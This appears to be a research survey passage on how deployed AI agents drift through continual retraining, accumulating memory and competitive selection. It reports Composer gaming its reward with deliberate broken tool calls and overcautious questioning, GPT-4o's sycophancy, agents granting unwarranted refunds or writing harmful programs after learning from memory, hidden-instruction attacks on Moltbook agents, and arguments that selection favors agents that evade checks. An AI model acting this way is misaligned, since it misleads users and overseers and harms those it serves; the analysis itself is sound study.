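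Jackson and colleagues also report two failures. The first involved tool calls, the requests by which Composer reads files or runs commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with a broken call, so Composer learned to make one on tasks where it was likely to fail. For example, if success earned 1 and failure earned −1, an attempt with a 20 percent chance of success would earn −0.6 on average, while a broken call would earn 0. The reward is enough to produce broken calls without any planning by the model, though Jackson and colleagues call them deliberate. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, but they don't explain how they noticed it.

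The second failure came from rewarding Composer partly for the edits it made. Because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but the reward did not discourage asking too often, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor caught this by monitoring that share and then changed the reward.

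A short simulation of one checkpoint would probably have missed the decline in edits, because a single overcautious version looks much like a sensible one. Simulating many rounds of the retraining loop could expose both the decline and the broken calls, provided the simulation used Cursor's actual rules for scoring and discarding examples. A crude imitation of users would be enough to expose the broken calls, because their reward did not depend on users' opinions.

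Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a larger risk when training on live use than in simulated training, but is also easier to detect, because real users object when their work doesn't get done. Simulated training can also encourage cheating. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports Cursor's warning that training on more synthetic tasks had made its next model more prone to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the developer intended. However, real users help detect cheating only if they object and the company records the objection. In the broken-call case, Cursor was discarding that evidence.

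### When users approve of the wrong behavior

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, even though users approved of the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

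Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behavior was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

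In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that a longer test would have helped, but duration alone can't explain the failure, because the problem became obvious within three days of release. A longer A/B test would probably have given the same result if it still measured whether users liked the responses. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when user results look good.

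### Continual learning or frozen models

Cursor's practice is unusual, since most providers train a model, freeze its weights and release a new version months later. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that freezing the weights is a mistake wherever a deployed system still receives a usable reward and its environment is too complex to master in advance. They say a frozen model falls behind because its own actions change the environment, the environment also changes independently, the people in charge revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered.

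Their main example outside software is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a system that kept learning how to match drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver, which changes which matches are possible next. According to the Lyft paper they cite, the system enabled millions of additional rides and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft tested it by alternating between the old and new systems in live use. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

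The main argument for frozen models is that a company can examine a fixed model at length, list its failures and know that customers are using the version it examined. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model will degrade anyway, or need people to intervene, and that both carry risks. This shows that a provider must eventually update the model, but not that updating every few hours is safer than updating every few months. A five-hour cycle leaves little time for people to try each version, and only expert testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o before its release. But OpenAI's slower, conventional release process didn't prevent the failure.

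Behdin and colleagues accept that their argument fails where no trustworthy reward exists. Purchasing may be such a case, because a manager approves an order within the hour, but evidence that the supplier was a bad choice may take months to appear. An agent that learned continually from approvals would become better at getting orders approved, but not necessarily at choosing good suppliers.

### A short loop with people in it

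Providers can therefore retrain on user responses at very different intervals, which are largely theirs to choose. In May 2025, OpenAI reported that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o over the preceding year, or about one every ten weeks.

| Product | Time between versions | Versions in 180 days | Complete rounds in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 2,160 to 2,880 | 2 |
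| Cursor Composer | about 5 hours at the fastest | up to 864 | 0 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | about 10 weeks | 2 or 3 | 0 |

Companies can also use the same signal more slowly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor by July 2026. Cursor says the two companies trained a new model, Grok 4.5, on data that included trillions of tokens recording how users interact with code and software tools. Those interactions affect customers only when the new model is released.

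The interval between updates has lower limits. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer and feedback to arrive less often, about finished results. The provider also needs enough data for each update. The purchasing firm's 200 agents produce 400 million tokens a day, so they would take two and a half days to produce one billion. A vendor could reach that total sooner by combining data from many customers.

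A simulation can shorten the wait by generating the interactions itself, which is affordable for dozens of rounds. At the price used earlier, $1 per million tokens, a round with a billion tokens costs $1,000. The 22 rounds in the pricing example would therefore cost $22,000, and a full 180 days at Composer's pace would cost $864,000. These figures exclude the cost of training and of simulating the users.

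Cursor trains Composer mostly in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues say that imitating the computer is much easier than imitating the person who directs the work. Imitating the computer still takes care, because a model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake, according to Cursor researcher Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

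Researchers usually use a formula to simulate how people respond to a deployed system. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they used the bank's model to calculate how much loan applicants would change features such as their number of open credit lines. A language model playing the user would give more varied responses, but training against it would teach the agent to do whatever that model responds well to, even if real customers would respond differently.

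Replaying recorded reactions lets a developer avoid inventing users, but the recordings cover only reactions to what earlier versions did. Once the agent starts making offers that no supplier has seen, there is no recorded reply to use. Recordings from the first week also can't show how a manager will respond in the fourth month, after approving thousands of orders. A developer can use a simulated loop to find flaws in its own scoring rules, as in the broken-call case, but it needs to observe real users for months to learn which behavior their approval will end up rewarding.

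## Accumulating memory in agents that run for months

An agent can also change when nobody retrains its model, because its memory store keeps growing. By day 120, a purchasing agent's next decision depends on which of its 24,000 interactions remain in memory, in what form, and which ones a search retrieves.

### How one fact goes wrong

Suppose a supplier offers the firm a 4 percent discount on orders above 500 units. The fact passes through a loop with five steps, and an error can enter at each one:

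1. **Write.** After the negotiation, the model writes a note. If the note mentions a volume discount but omits the 500 units, the threshold is lost unless the software also keeps the original conversation.
2. **Summarize.** To save space, the software has the model condense older notes from time to time. The model works from its previous summary, so a detail it drops once does not come back.
3. **Retrieve.** Before the next order, a search returns the few notes closest in meaning to the task. With 30 suppliers' discounts in the store, it may return the wrong supplier's.
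4. **Act.** The model reads the notes and places the order. It may rely on a discount that ended in March.
5. **Write again.** The software saves the order as a completed purchase. A later search can return this record as support for the outdated discount.

Errors compound in the fifth step because the agent later reads its own mistakes. Losses also compound in the second step. If every rewrite lost a random one percent of the stored details, 61 percent would remain after 50 rewrites and 16 percent after 180. An agent that summarizes every night would reach 180 rewrites in six months, while one that summarizes after every interaction would reach that number on its first day.

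Writing to memory is hard because the model must decide what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, call the resulting loss compression aging. They distinguish it from interference aging, where similar entries crowd out the right one, and revision aging, where the agent uses an outdated value. They also describe maintenance aging, which follows an operation on the agent itself, such as replacing its model while keeping its old memories.

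### Fifty sessions with a growing memory

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, AgingBench, to measure the four kinds of aging. A program plants facts in synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant. In one history, the user gives their library membership number in the second session and mentions the numbers of an uncle, a cousin and other people in the following sessions. At several checkpoints, the agent has to give the user's own number, and the benchmark compares the answer with the correct one.

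The main experiments used histories of 50 sessions with ten checkpoints, the first at session 8 and the last at session 50. They covered ten memory systems and six kinds of assistant work, usually with 18 histories for each pairing of system and model. All the facts tracked across checkpoints appeared in the first eight sessions, so any later decline came from what happened to the memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at sessions 8 and 50 for three memory designs and for a model that reads the whole history.

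| Memory design | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 93 → 8 | 100 → 94 | 97 → 97 |
| Search over the unedited history | 95 → 58 | 99 → 62 | 98 → 69 |
| Notebook that the model edits after each session | 48 → 19 | 90 → 87 | 97 → 92 |
| Latest session plus a summary of the older ones | 52 → 7 | 49 → 2 | 91 → 8 |

Newer models nearly eliminated the decline when they read the full history or kept the notebook themselves. They helped much less with the search, because even a better model can't use a passage that the search didn't return. The summary failed with all three models. Its word limit was 2 percent of the length of the history it replaced, so the model had to discard most of what it had read.

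Two memory systems given the same conversation history lost track of the user's favorite skincare brand in different ways. GPT-6 Luna's summary still included the brand at session 30, but the line had moved close to the end as the summary grew. The summary then exceeded its limit, the software cut text from the end, and the brand was gone by session 35. GPT-4o mini's notebook recorded the brand as a store, so from session 12 the agent answered with a neighbor's brand. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 of its notes and left five.

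These failures are hard to notice in deployment. When the search failed, GPT-4o mini seldom admitted that it didn't know and increasingly gave another person's value. The benchmark may encourage this by asking only for a name or number. Zhu and colleagues also turned some questions into tasks, such as asking for an email to the user's nutritionist without giving her name. Accuracy fell from the earliest sessions, and the agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of the failures.

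### Finding the step that failed

The same wrong answer can come from different steps in the loop. Zhu and colleagues separate them by rerunning a question with parts of the memory system replaced:

- **Retrieval error** is the gain in accuracy when a perfect search returns every relevant entry from the agent's own store.
- **Writing error** is the further gain when the agent receives the relevant passages of the original conversations instead.
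- **Use error** is what remains wrong even then.

One question was which bank was connected to a user's budgeting app. Six of seven memory systems gave the bank connected to another person's app. Perfect search corrected three of them. The other three had not stored which bank the user's app was connected to, so they answered correctly only when given the original conversation.

Given the relevant passages, GPT-6 Luna had use errors on at most 3 percent of questions. When Zhu and colleagues mixed those passages into the context that the memory system had supplied, the error rate rose to as much as 20 percent at session 50. Some of the decline therefore comes from the surrounding notes, even when the right note is present.

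### Changing the model behind the notes

To test a model change, Zhu and colleagues had one model build a memory for 30 sessions and then had another model take over writing it. The same model answered the questions throughout, and a control run kept the original writer. Systems that store passages or extracted facts lost at most about 3 percentage points more of their facts than the control. Systems that rewrite their memory changed much more.

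Notebooks begun by GPT-6 Luna lost on average 18 points more of their facts after GPT-4o mini took over, and notebooks begun by GPT-4o mini kept on average 21 points more after GPT-6 Luna took over. Both results varied widely between histories, with standard deviations of 25 and 30 points respectively.

Upgrading the model can also damage an agent's memory. Summaries begun by Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 64 percentage points more of their facts when the newer Haiku 5.5 took over. Haiku 5.5 was better at reading but discarded more when it summarized. By session 50, its own summaries had lost 88 percent of the facts, compared with 30 percent for Haiku 4.5.

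The purchasing firm's provider changes the model after 90 days, when each agent has had 18,000 interactions. A short simulation can include this change by starting with a large memory and swapping the model. But in the firm, the model that writes the notes and the model that reads them would change together, so the experimenters would have to swap both.

### Sessions, updates and days

An AgingBench history has 50 or 200 sessions. A decline measured in sessions has no fixed length in days. A personal assistant that talks to its user once a day takes almost seven months to reach 200 sessions, while a purchasing agent has that many interactions in a day.

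Sessions are not always the right unit either. In one set of 200-session histories, Zhu and colleagues varied how often a fact changed, such as which coworking space the user rented. The agent used GPT-6 Luna and searched the unedited history.

| Number of versions of the fact | Current version correct | Previous version correct | Number of versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 93% | 69% |
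| 10 | 96% | 82% | 46% |
| 20 | 53% | 21% | 0% |
| 30 | 32% | 8% | 0% |

Every history had the same number of sessions, and accuracy on facts that never changed stayed at 96 percent or above, so the decline came from the number of updates. Accuracy fell suddenly because the search reliably found the current version until there were more versions than passages returned by one search. If a supplier changes its price every week, a purchasing agent would have ten versions of the price after ten weeks and twenty after twenty weeks. A simulation that ended after ten weeks would give almost no warning of the decline.

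Reading the whole history prevented most of this decline. With 30 versions, GPT-6 Luna still gave the current version correctly in 83 percent of cases, but it counted the versions correctly in only 6 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such information in a structured record that the software updates, such as a table of prices with dates.

Other changes do depend on the calendar. Suppose each supplier's terms change at random, on average once every 90 days, and the agent doesn't check its notes against them. After four hours, 0.2 percent of the notes would be out of date, rising to 28 percent after 30 days and 86 percent after 180 days. Running six months of interactions in an afternoon would not reproduce this if the simulated suppliers kept their first-day terms, so a compressed simulation has to change the environment as well as the date.

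| Change in the memory | What drives it | In a four-hour run of the purchasing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Details lost in summaries | number of rewrites | 240 if the agent rewrites after every interaction, 0 if it rewrites nightly |
| Similar notes crowding out the right one | number of similar notes | notes from 240 interactions instead of 36,000 |
| Notes about superseded terms | changes in the world, mostly by calendar | almost none, unless the experimenters change the terms |
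| New model behind old notes | the provider's release schedule | none, unless the experimenters swap the model |

Changes driven by counts are easier to simulate. AgingBench already compresses them into fewer sessions, putting as much competing material in its 50-session histories as in its 200-session histories. Testing one memory system with one of the two GPT models on 18 histories cost between $1 and $18 in model calls, with repeated calls free. Still, one agent at the purchasing firm handles 180 times as many sessions as a 200-session history contains.

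### Learning the wrong lesson from success

An accurate memory can also make an agent behave worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term misevolution for cases where an agent's process of improving itself leads to harmful behavior. The paper tests several such processes, including retraining, tool-making and memory, and the model's weights stayed fixed in the memory experiments.

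Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through a set of software problems in three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful programs, first without any memory and then with the strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it produced a working harmful program rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

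The strategies came from ordinary programming work. Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on past experience without considering whether it suited the new request. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9 percent and cut harmful programs to 13.1 percent, which recovered only part of the loss. Extra text about coding might weaken refusals whatever its content, so a useful control would be an agent with equally long, neutral notes.

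In another experiment, the memory recorded which actions had earned good ratings. For example, a customer service agent might find that past refunds had earned high ratings, then offer one to a customer who hadn't asked for it. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and tested seven models on them. No model gave an unsafe response without the memories, but with them, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in more than 60 percent of cases.

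### The fall at round 60

The experimenters wrote the histories used in the 40 cases. To see whether an agent would build up such a history itself, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

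The agent would have appeared safe in a test that stopped at round 50. Shao and colleagues describe only one collapse, and each checkpoint had only ten questions, so the experiment doesn't show that 60 rounds is a typical time to failure. If a single event caused the collapse, the same agent could have failed at round 5 or round 500.

For failures of this kind, testing more agents can replace testing for longer. Suppose a misleading reward occurs at random in one of every 5,000 interactions. One purchasing agent has a 5 percent chance of encountering it in a four-hour run of 240 interactions, and is almost certain to encounter it within 180 days. But if all 200 agents run for four hours, about nine will encounter it. Experimenters could also insert the event on purpose and record what each agent does next.

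A short simulation can represent an event only if the event affects a new memory store the same way it affects an old one. A single refund is easy to find in a store with 50 entries, but in a store with 20,000 it may never appear in search results, or it may join hundreds of similar refunds and become harder to correct. Experimenters would have to test the event with both small and large stores, which they can do without waiting for a large store to build up in service.

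### Eleven newer models

Some of the same researchers repeated the 40-case test at the Shanghai AI Laboratory with newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, compared 11 models with and without the misleading memories. The table gives the percentage of responses that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged unsafe for four of the models, first without the memories and then with them.

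| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |

In customer service, ten of the 11 models reached unsafe response rates of at least 90 percent. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe response in any domain, so the effect depends on the model. In sales, the other ten models were already unsafe in 40 to 80 percent of cases without any memories, which the 2025 study had not found with its models. Accumulation therefore cannot explain all of the high sales figures.

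A written warning again had uneven results. It reduced GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in sales from 100 percent to zero but left its rate in customer service at 100 percent, and it raised Kimi K2's rate in sales from 80 to 100 percent. Each domain had only ten cases, so one response changes a rate by ten percentage points.

These before-and-after comparisons use a ready-made history, so they measure how an agent behaves once it has a misleading memory, not how long a deployed agent would take to acquire one. Of these memory experiments, only the 100-round simulation addresses timing, and its result was determined by how generous the simulated customer was with ratings.

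### Turning a short run into a rate

A half-life is a tempting way to extend a short test. Applied to an agent's persona, the role and character set out in its instructions, it would be the number of interactions after which half of the agent's original fidelity to that persona remains:

fidelity after n interactions = starting fidelity × 2^(−n/half-life)

Suppose a purchasing agent's measured fidelity to its role as a cautious buyer falls by 3 percent over 240 interactions in a four-hour run. The formula gives a half-life of about 5,500 interactions, or 27 days. If the measurement could be wrong by two percentage points in either direction, the half-life could be anywhere from 16 to 83 days.

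The formula also assumes that the agent loses the same fraction in every interval, which the memory experiments give reason to doubt. The notebook lost 86 notes in one update, the search worked until the number of versions passed a threshold, and the service agent was stable for 50 rounds. Neither AgingBench nor the misevolution tests measured fidelity to a persona, so the half-life can't be taken directly from their results.

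A persona may not decay the way a note does, because many systems, including Emergence World, insert it into every context, so its text stays the same however old the agent is. It can still lose influence as other text accumulates around it. In systems that let the agent edit its own instructions, the persona itself can change, and one edit affects every later interaction.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulates 847 workflows using assumed behavior for GPT-4 and Claude models, without observing any deployed agents. In the simulation, task success was 87.3 percent in stable systems and 50.6 percent in drifting ones, and the first detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions.

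The paper's limitations section could mislead readers because it refers to observation windows of up to 18 months and to data from financial services, while the methods section describes the 3 to 18 months as simulated equivalents. The longest workflow has 1,847 interactions, which a purchasing agent would complete in just over nine days.

The comparison between drifting and stable systems is also partly circular. Rath sorts the workflows by a stability index with 12 components, one of which is how often people had to intervene. The paper then reports that the unstable workflows needed three times as many interventions. The index may still be useful for monitoring, and the proposed causes, such as old material filling the context, are reasonable hypotheses. But the rates can't be used to set the speed of another simulation because they came from a simulation.

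### Must a closed society of agents become unsafe?

A stronger claim is that decline is certain under some conditions, whatever its rate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it began. They represent safety as an ideal distribution over possible outputs, which reflects human judgments about what is acceptable. In each round of their model:

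1. The agents together produce a sample of outputs, which an internal filter may select from.
2. Every agent refits its weights to that sample and nothing else.
3. The next round starts from the new weights.

Isolation means that, given the agents' present state, their next state does not depend on the ideal distribution. No fresh information about human standards enters. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then applies:

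information about the standard after round t + 1 ≤ information about the standard after round t

"Information" here means mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. It behaves like the detail in a chain of photocopies, where no copy can contain details of the original that the previous copy lacked.

The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so it shows that the agents can't recover lost information, but not that they must lose any. Wang and colleagues use finite samples to explain why loss occurs. Suppose that a safe response to some emergency makes up one in 100,000 outputs. A sample of 10,000 will lack it about 90 percent of the time, and retraining on such a sample does nothing directly to preserve it. Models retrained on generated text lose rare words in a similar way. A neural network may still keep a behavior that is missing from one round's sample,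 since related examples can support it, so the speed of the loss remains an empirical question.

The purchasing firm doesn't meet the premise, because its agents' weights come from a provider that trains on outside data, and those weights stay fixed while the memories grow. Outside information can also enter when managers approve orders, suppliers reject offers, or a provider withdraws a bad model version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In the theory of retraining, even a small steady share of outside data can keep a model from drifting.

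Isolation can still last for a while. If the firm's agents read and edit each other's notes all night and nobody checks them until a monthly review, the notes go 30 days without correction. The theorem about weights doesn't cover notes, but the same reasoning applies: once every copy of the notes has lost a safety rule, the agents can't recover it from the notes. The important quantity is then how much the notes change between reviews. A simulation can measure this if it has the right number of interactions and no simulated reviewer.

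Contact with outsiders doesn't guarantee safety either, because an agent can be in constant contact with users and still receive nothing that corrects it. In the 100-round service simulation, the damaging signal was a customer's high rating for an unreasonable refund. Wang and colleagues define isolation as the absence of information about the safety standard, and such a rating carries the wrong information.

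### Two days on Moltbook

Moltbook, the platform in the title, is a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. To test how taking part affected agents, Liu and colleagues ran them for 48 hours using OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent's core instructions in a file the agent can edit. They then attacked four models with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions, for example to hand over passwords or visit another site. They tested each model with the original file and with a version that one agent, running on MiniMax-M2.1, had edited during the 48 hours.

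| Model | Successful attacks, original file | Successful attacks, edited file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | 33% |

The edited file made every model at least slightly harder to attack, though for MiniMax-M2.1 and Qwen3-235B the difference was one attack out of 30. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the forum's content. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety, which they take as a sign of heavy human influence.

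This result counts against treating Moltbook as an example of inevitable decay. The test measured resistance to hidden instructions, though, so the edited file might have made the agents worse at something else. The result also doesn't refute the theorem of Wang and colleagues, because Moltbook is not a closed society and the agents' weights did not change.

The agents' starting instructions also affected how much the agents changed. Agents told to put security first and verify everything mostly left their files unchanged. With more trusting instructions, the more capable models edited their files, while the weaker ones mostly read posts without changing anything. A simulation that uses a cheaper, weaker model could therefore miss the change.

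None of these studies followed a deployed agent with persistent memory for weeks. Liu and colleagues used a real platform but stopped after two days, and Emergence World ran for 15 days in a simulated town. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the declines they measured also build up over weeks of deployment. A company could save a copy of its agents' memory every week and test each copy with the same questions, as AgingBench does at its checkpoints. This could show whether errors grow with the number of interactions or the number of days.

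## Selection among competing agent designs

The average behavior of the purchasing firm's agents can change even if no individual agent does. At each monthly review, the firm can cancel one design and deploy more copies of another, and its competitors can do the same. After enough reviews, most agents in service may share a trait that was rare at the start and that nobody intended to spread.

### What varies, who chooses and how a design spreads

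Two purchasing agents can differ in much more than their model. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort the parts of an agent into assets, architecture and model weights in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of programming agents that revise themselves. Assets are the agent's memory, tools, context and skills (stored instructions for recurring kinds of tasks). Architecture covers the harness, the order of the steps and the division of work among several agents. A change to the weights usually affects more decisions than a change to one skill, and is harder to trace or reverse.

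| Part of the design | Who usually chooses | How the choice spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | the provider, by releasing or withdrawing a version, and buyers, by renewing a contract | every customer gets an identical copy |
| Harness, tools and instructions | the vendor or the firm's own engineers | engineers copy files, and rivals imitate what they can see |
| Skills | engineers, or software that manages the skill library | every agent that reads the library gets the new skill |

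Users also select among agents when they pick one from a menu. A ranking has the same effect if a company automatically sends more work to the top-ranked agent.

Computers copy files almost perfectly, so new agent variants rarely arise by accident. Most come from deliberate changes by developers or from agents editing themselves. Developers also borrow features from rivals, which Boudry and Friederich call horizontal transmission in *The Selfish Machine?*. They note that this mixes lines of descent, since a product may inherit features from several unrelated products. A vendor could copy a competitor's instructions and run them on a different model, so the instructions can spread even as the original model falls out of use.

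### From a growth advantage to months

The discrete replicator equation describes how a design's share of the population changes over one cycle, meaning one round of choosing such as the monthly review:

new share = old share × growth factor ÷ average growth factor

The growth factor is the number of agents with that design after the round divided by the number before it. With only two designs, the ratio between their shares changes by the same factor every cycle. A design with 1 percent of the population has a ratio of 1 to 99, and at 50 percent the ratio is 1 to 1, so it has to grow 99-fold:

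cycles needed = ln 99 ÷ ln(1 + advantage)

A design that grows 5 percent faster per cycle than its rival needs about 94 cycles to go from a 1 percent share to a 50 percent share, and one that grows 20 percent faster needs about 25. Going from 50 to 99 percent takes as many cycles again.

| Length of one cycle | Time from 1% to 50%, growing 5% faster | Time from 1% to 50%, growing 20% faster |
|---|---|---|
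| a day | 3 months | 25 days |
| a week | 22 months | 6 months |
| a month | 7.8 years | 2.1 years |
| a quarter | 24 years | 6.3 years |

The firm holds six monthly reviews in 180 days. Starting from 1 percent, the design with the 20 percent advantage would reach 2.9 percent in that time, and the one with the 5 percent advantage would reach 1.3 percent. Among 200 agents, the first design would grow from two agents to six, and the second would still have only two or three. Somebody watching the firm for half a year would see very little change, even if the stronger design was on course to take half the population in two years.

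The length of a cycle isn't always obvious. If only a tenth of supply contracts come up for renewal each month, a design that does 20 percent better among those contracts gains only about 2 percent a month overall. The same total gain then takes roughly 20 years instead of two.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that many AI generations could pass within minutes. Agents can be copied that quickly, but somebody also has to judge each generation, and a manager approves an agent's choice of supplier long before there is proof that the choice was bad. A firm that selected among designs every day would therefore favor those whose results look good within a day. Zhou and colleagues describe the same trade-off for agents that update themselves, where early adoption relies on fresh but incomplete evidence and waiting allows broader checks.

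The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays constant. Buyers can change their rules for choosing, and an advantage can shrink as a design spreads. A purchasing agent that bluffs about rival bids may do well while bluffing is rare, then lose its edge once suppliers expect it. If its advantage started at 20 percent and fell steadily to zero as its share of the population rose to 30 percent, its share would settle at 30 percent. Measuring the advantage in a simulation at a share of 1 percent, and assuming it stays constant, would lead to a prediction that the design makes up half the population after 26 cycles.

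### Separating selection from other changes

A population's average behavior can also move for reasons unrelated to selection, such as a provider retraining the model behind every design. The Price equation separates the two. Let z be some measurable trait of an agent and w its growth factor, with a bar marking an average over all the agents at the start:

change in z̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + average of (w × Δz) ÷ w̄

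The covariance term, Cov, measures selection. It is positive when agents with more of the trait spread faster and negative when they spread more slowly. The other term measures change within designs, where Δz is the change in the trait between an agent and its successors.

For example, a firm may use two agent designs, a cautious one that passes a larger share of orders to a manager for approval and a bolder one that passes a smaller share. At the review, the firm shifts 20 contracts from the cautious design to the bolder one. In the same month, the provider issues a new model, and both designs begin to ask for approval less often.

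| | Agents before | Agents after | Orders passed to a manager before | Orders passed to a manager after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious design | 100 | 80 | 20% | 17% |
| Bolder design | 100 | 120 | 10% | 7% |
| All agents | 200 | 200 | 15% | 11% |

The average fell by four points. The shift in contracts alone would have lowered it from 15 to 14 percent, so selection accounts for one point of the drop and the new model for three. A manager who looked only at the average might blame the purchasing department, although most of the change came from the provider.

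Turnover means that a new version replaces an old one for any reason, so it can happen without selection. Evidence of selection has to show that several variants were available and that those with a particular trait spread faster because of that trait.

### Why luck decides in a ten-agent simulation

The replicator equation describes a population so large that luck averages out. The Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, includes luck. At each step it picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its design's growth factor, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This continues until all the agents share one design. If k of N agents start with a design whose growth factor is r times its rival's, the chance that this design takes over is:

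(1 − r^(−k)) ÷ (1 − r^(−N))

When r is exactly 1, the chance is k/N.

| Agents at the start | Equal designs | 5% advantage | 20% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 2 of 200 | 1% | 9% | 31% |
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

In a ten-agent simulation that starts with five agents of each design, the design with a 5 percent advantage loses 44 percent of the time. A researcher would need about 530 complete runs for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this result from a coin toss at the usual significance level. A single run, however long, ends with one winner and provides almost no evidence about why it won.

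Even in a large population, a better design can disappear by chance if it starts out rare. If two of the firm's 200 agents have a design with a 5 percent advantage, that design disappears 91 percent of the time. The figure of 94 cycles therefore applies only to designs that survive this early risk. Most good designs would also disappear in a simulation that starts with one agent of each kind.

Measuring how well a design performs introduces more luck. Suppose managers approve 50 percent of one design's orders unchanged and 52.5 percent of the other's. In four hours, five agents of each design handle a total of 1,200 interactions per design, and the worse design would have the higher approval rate 11 percent of the time. Telling the designs apart reliably takes about 6,300 orders each if the orders are independent, which they often aren't because all ten agents deal with the same suppliers.

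### Whether competition favors undesirable traits

Hendrycks argues that this kind of selection will tend to spread harmful behavior. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three. Even a model that a developer trains from scratch resembles its predecessors, because the developer reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked. The argument then goes as follows:

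1. Competition pushes companies to adopt whichever agents get the best results.
2. An agent with weaker constraints has more options. If one agent must never break the law and another must only avoid getting caught, the second can take a profitable shortcut that the first cannot.
3. Companies deploy more copies of the less constrained agent, and rivals either imitate it or lose business.
4. As months or years pass without visible mistakes, companies check their agents less, which leaves more room for such shortcuts.

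Hendrycks calls the resulting traits "selfish" in the biologist's sense because they help a design spread to the detriment of others, whether or not the agent intends to survive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. This would count as selfish because it reduces human control over the systems' internal workings.

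Ranking agents against each other could add to the pressure. If the firm keeps only the better-performing half of its agents, an agent gains as much from spoiling another agent's deal as from improving its own.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. They object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants survive. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and aggressive animals often leave no offspring. In the same way, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on what the people doing the selecting want. They acknowledge that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army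 might want lethal machines.

Hendrycks anticipates part of this and answers that selecting against selfish traits may make an agent less competitive, and that someone else can still build the more selfish version.

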